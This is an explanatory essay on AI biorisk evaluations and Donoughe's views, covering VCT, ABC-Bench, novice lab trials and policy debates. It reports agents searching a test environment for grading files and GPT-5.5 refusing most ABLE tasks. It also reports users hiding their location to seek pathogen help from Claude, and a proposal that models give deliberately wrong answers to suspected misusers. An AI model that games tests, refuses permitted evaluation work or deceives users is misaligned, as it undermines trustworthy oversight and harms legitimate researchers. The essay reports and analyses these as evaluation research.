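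Agents may also look for clues about how the test works. When Reflection AI ran Fragment Design with its own stricter scoring, its model Beam and another called Inkling 1T searched the test environment for files that might reveal the grading criteria. They found nothing useful, but designers of such tests need to keep the answers where agents can't access them.

To find out whether success in simulation carried over to a real laboratory, the ABC-Bench team had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a robot. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit, photographs of the robot and the locations of the materials. When the code produced errors, the assistant passed the error messages to the model, which corrected the code. The team did this three times, and DNA sequencing confirmed a correct assembly each time.

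This is good evidence that the code worked, but three trials are too few to show how reliable the method is. A method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row one time in eight. The kit also came with a test piece of DNA that its maker had chosen because it assembles well, so the experiment didn't show that a model could handle a difficult assembly.

Besides ABC-Bench, SecureBio developed ABLE, a set of nine tasks that test whether agents can use specialised biological AI tools to design proteins. GPT-5.5 refused most of these tasks so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about the model's ability.

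### Do high scores mean real-world risk?

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. They considered VCT substantially more informative than the other two most common benchmarks because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to look up. But they concluded that the available tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They thought a low score would be reassuring, but that a high score was ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. Donoughe and Götting were among those who gave feedback on the article.

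One objection is that laboratory work takes physical skill, which people learn through practice and which a written test can't measure. Another is that making a virus requires equipment and materials that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both objections had some merit but that neither settled the matter, because not all practical knowledge is physical and many people already have access to laboratories.

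It is also unclear who would benefit, because someone has to know quite a lot of virology before they can ask the kind of question in VCT. SecureBio partly accepts this, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where the test's questions start. The novice study only partly supports this argument, because its participants received ready-made questions and didn't have to work out what to ask.

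A small trial by Reflection AI suggests that there can be a large gap between how well a model answers questions and how well it guides a novice. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Both models had scored more than twice as high as experts on the VCT-2 questions, but nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero on their plans. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, far more than anyone else. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much the models helped, and Reflection AI had a commercial interest in finding that Beam was safe to release.

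SecureBio cautions in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that its ABC-Bench agent tests cover a narrow part of what an attacker would need to do and don't show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

The tests are also becoming less informative as scores rise. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai said that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated", meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard, partly to see when a test becomes saturated.

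When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests.

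## Views on AI, scientists and biosecurity

Donoughe has explained his views mainly in his farewell post of mid-2026 and, more briefly, in the TIME article of April 2025. In the post, he says he thinks people should prepare for a near future in which AI could do almost all the cognitive work of scientists without their input, though he says this outcome isn't certain and the prospect brings him no joy. Mueller, in his part of the same post, writes more confidently that superhuman AI scientists are "around the corner".

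### When models know more than the examiners

Most biology benchmarks rely on experts to write the questions and check one another's answers. Donoughe argues that this method stops working once models outperform the best scientists, because nobody can write a reliable answer key.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a model that has learned to answer as the experts would, mistakes included, scores 100%. So above 90%, a higher score can mean a worse model. The test's makers don't know which ten answers to fix, because they believed those answers when they wrote them.

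SecureBio's hardest tests had probably not reached this point in April 2026, since GPT-5.5 still got nearly half the questions wrong. But on VCT, human scores had already stopped being a useful standard for judging models.

Donoughe's remedy is to set tasks that experts can't do but can check. In mathematics, researchers could ask a model for a new proof. In biology, they could ask it to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run, then run the experiment. The model can't have read the answer anywhere, and experts' mistaken beliefs can't get into the answer key. Donoughe says SecureBio is putting a lot of effort into this approach and finds it promising so far, but he gives no results.

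OpenAI tried something similar with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, and several rounds of laboratory experiments measured whether the changes made the procedure more efficient, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals. The drawback is that getting each answer takes laboratory time.

Donoughe admits that prediction tests can't judge a new idea, research direction or theory, because its value may take years to appear and be hard to trace. He also thinks the most consequential science is of this kind. This is a large gap in the remedy, because choosing what to work on is part of a scientist's cognitive work. Prediction tests alone could therefore never show that AI can do all of that work.

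*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested a small part of that judgement. AI agents received the records from 20 decision points in real drug discovery and genomics projects and had to commit to the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge.

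That result counts against the idea that AI was close to replacing scientists in September 2026. However, the criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so an agent that thought of a better experiment would have lost marks. Donoughe sees the same weakness in expert-written tests.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

A common objection to Donoughe's forecast is that much of a biologist's expertise is tacit, meaning physical skill or intuition that nobody can write down. He replies that how much of it is tacit is an empirical question. He says SecureBio has found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think.

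He gives no data for these findings in the post. SecureBio's published work offers some support for the first two, because experts did poorly on VCT even in their own specialties and often missed the consensus answer. It offers little evidence on the third. Virologists wrote the VCT questions and could only include knowledge they could put into words, so a model could get a perfect score without having any of the knowledge they couldn't express.

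The dispute over tacit knowledge also depends on whether it means judgement or manual skill. A model might learn from text and images how to judge why a cell culture has died, but keeping the culture free of contamination takes manual practice. Donoughe's forecast is about cognitive work, so it could come true even if manual skill remains hard to acquire. Manual skill still matters a great deal for biosecurity, though, because someone has to do the laboratory work or get a machine to do it.

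Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, makes the opposing case that delicate procedures depend on muscle and sense memory, which people learn from mentors at the bench. Written instructions may also need adjusting to a laboratory's own water, reagents and equipment. Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* offers historical support for this view. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who compiled an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes, argues that the technology for biological weapons is commercially available because it also has peaceful uses, and that the real barrier is know-how, which is hard to transfer. But those programmes predate LLMs, so their history can't show how much know-how an AI model could pass on.

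### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. The research group Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to LLMs, but no training in laboratory methods.

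The tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

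The results suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the procedures' 22 steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

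Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Given the pooled estimate, mid-2025 models are unlikely to have an effect that large.

Biologists traditionally learn cell culture from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices in the internet-only group managed it without one, which supports Donoughe's view that scientists overrate this barrier. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learn some skills better by watching than by reading. DNA assembly and virus production were also harder for novices than the team's expert advisers had expected.

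Hong and colleagues thank Donoughe, Götting, Nedungadi and Sanders at SecureBio for help with the trial's design and operations, but Donoughe is not an author. Götting also sat on the trial's adjudication committee.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis based on the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Donoughe was not an author. In the original analysis, 56 people were counted as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. In their final attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

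Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. So some failures happened before manual skill mattered, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. The 41% may be too optimistic for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even among those 29, 17 failed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit, which seems reasonable, but better advice won't necessarily prevent failures at the bench.

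### Studying the scientist and the AI together

Donoughe argues that scientific knowledge increasingly comes from a person and an AI model working together, so researchers should study the pair as seriously as either one alone. Tests of the model alone can mislead, and he thinks safeguards must also account for how the pair behaves.

The online study of novices that he co-wrote supports his view. Novices with AI often did worse than the models alone, so the models' scores overstated what those users could achieve. Zhang and colleagues also found that 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers. AI made participants' confidence a somewhat better guide to their accuracy, but they were still badly overconfident, which a test of the model alone can't reveal. When they said they were completely confident, they scored only about 45% with AI and 35% without it.

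In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere. Wrong answers could do serious harm if the system mistook a vaccine researcher for an attacker. Donoughe doesn't repeat the proposal in his post.

Both this study and the Active Site trial tested novices, while Donoughe is mainly asking about working scientists. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running.

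Donoughe expects controlled studies to overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others, but he doesn't specify those ways. The Active Site trial could have done both. It supplied a working laboratory and broke the work into separate tasks, which would make success easier than in real life. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and more practised users might have got more help from the models. It's unclear how much this mattered, since people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

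Donoughe also wants researchers to observe scientists using AI in ordinary, messy laboratories. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, partly addresses this with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. The tasks still measure the agent rather than a scientist working with it.

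### Caution when mistakes are too costly

People have usually made new technologies safe by trying them, making mistakes and publishing what they learned. Donoughe thinks this worked because society could absorb each mistake. He thinks AI could plausibly help people engineer pathogens worse than any likely to arise naturally, and the world still can't respond reliably to outbreaks.

Learning from mistakes fails here, as a hypothetical example shows. If each of 1,000 research projects had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic, every project would look safe on its own, but the chance of at least one pandemic would be nearly 10%. People would learn from the mistake only after the pandemic had claimed victims.

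Donoughe offers no evidence in the post for his claim about engineered pathogens. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for building several layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable. Those viruses make Donoughe's claim more credible, but novel viruses aren't necessarily more harmful than existing ones.

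In the TIME interview, Donoughe told Chow that lack of expertise was a major reason why a fair number of past attempts to make biological weapons failed. Since AI models might now supply that expertise to almost anyone, he thought it worthwhile to be cautious about how such capabilities spread. He did not propose specific restrictions. The calls in the same article for restricted access and compulsory testing came from Hendrycks and Inglesby.

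Ouagrham-Gormley's research supports the historical part of this argument, since she also sees know-how as the barrier. She and Donoughe appear to differ on whether it can spread through a chatbot. If he is right that experts can put most of their knowledge into words, AI could remove an obstacle that stopped earlier attempts. But wider access to AI is less dangerous than he fears if most of that knowledge passes only from person to person.

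There is some evidence of people seeking this kind of help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five cases, made public by Anthropic, of people who hid which country they were in while asking Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases are a reason for caution, but requests alone don't show that the users had the means to carry out the work.

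Restricting access also has drawbacks. Inglesby told Chow that AI could speed up vaccine development and help scientists in countries with less specialist expertise work on local diseases. Those scientists might find it hardest to prove their credentials to an American AI company. Open publication also lets other researchers find errors and develop defences. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, warns that too much regulation could slow American biomedical research and too little could allow catastrophic misuse.

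Donoughe wants a process that lets scientists use AI for beneficial discoveries while minimising their capacity to cause catastrophic harm. He doesn't expect complete agreement on it and says a "good-enough" version is needed very soon. But he doesn't say what research it would restrict, who would decide, or how it would bind people outside established institutions, and people who share his general aim could still disagree about all of these.

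### The turn to preparedness

Donoughe's move to RAND follows from the same concerns. Tests can reveal a danger, but other organisations have to act on it. His concern extends beyond pandemics to disruptions that could affect how society as a whole functions. If he is right that tests will become less informative as models improve, governments may have to act without a clear measure of the risk, so it makes sense for him to turn to preparedness.

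RAND has published more specific proposals than Donoughe's. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND report from August sets out nine strategies for dealing with different kinds of people who might use AI to make and release a biological weapon. In the report, RAND thanks SecureBio for discussions. The report came out only weeks after Donoughe announced his move, so it is weak evidence of his own plans. RAND had apparently published nothing under his name by early December 2026.
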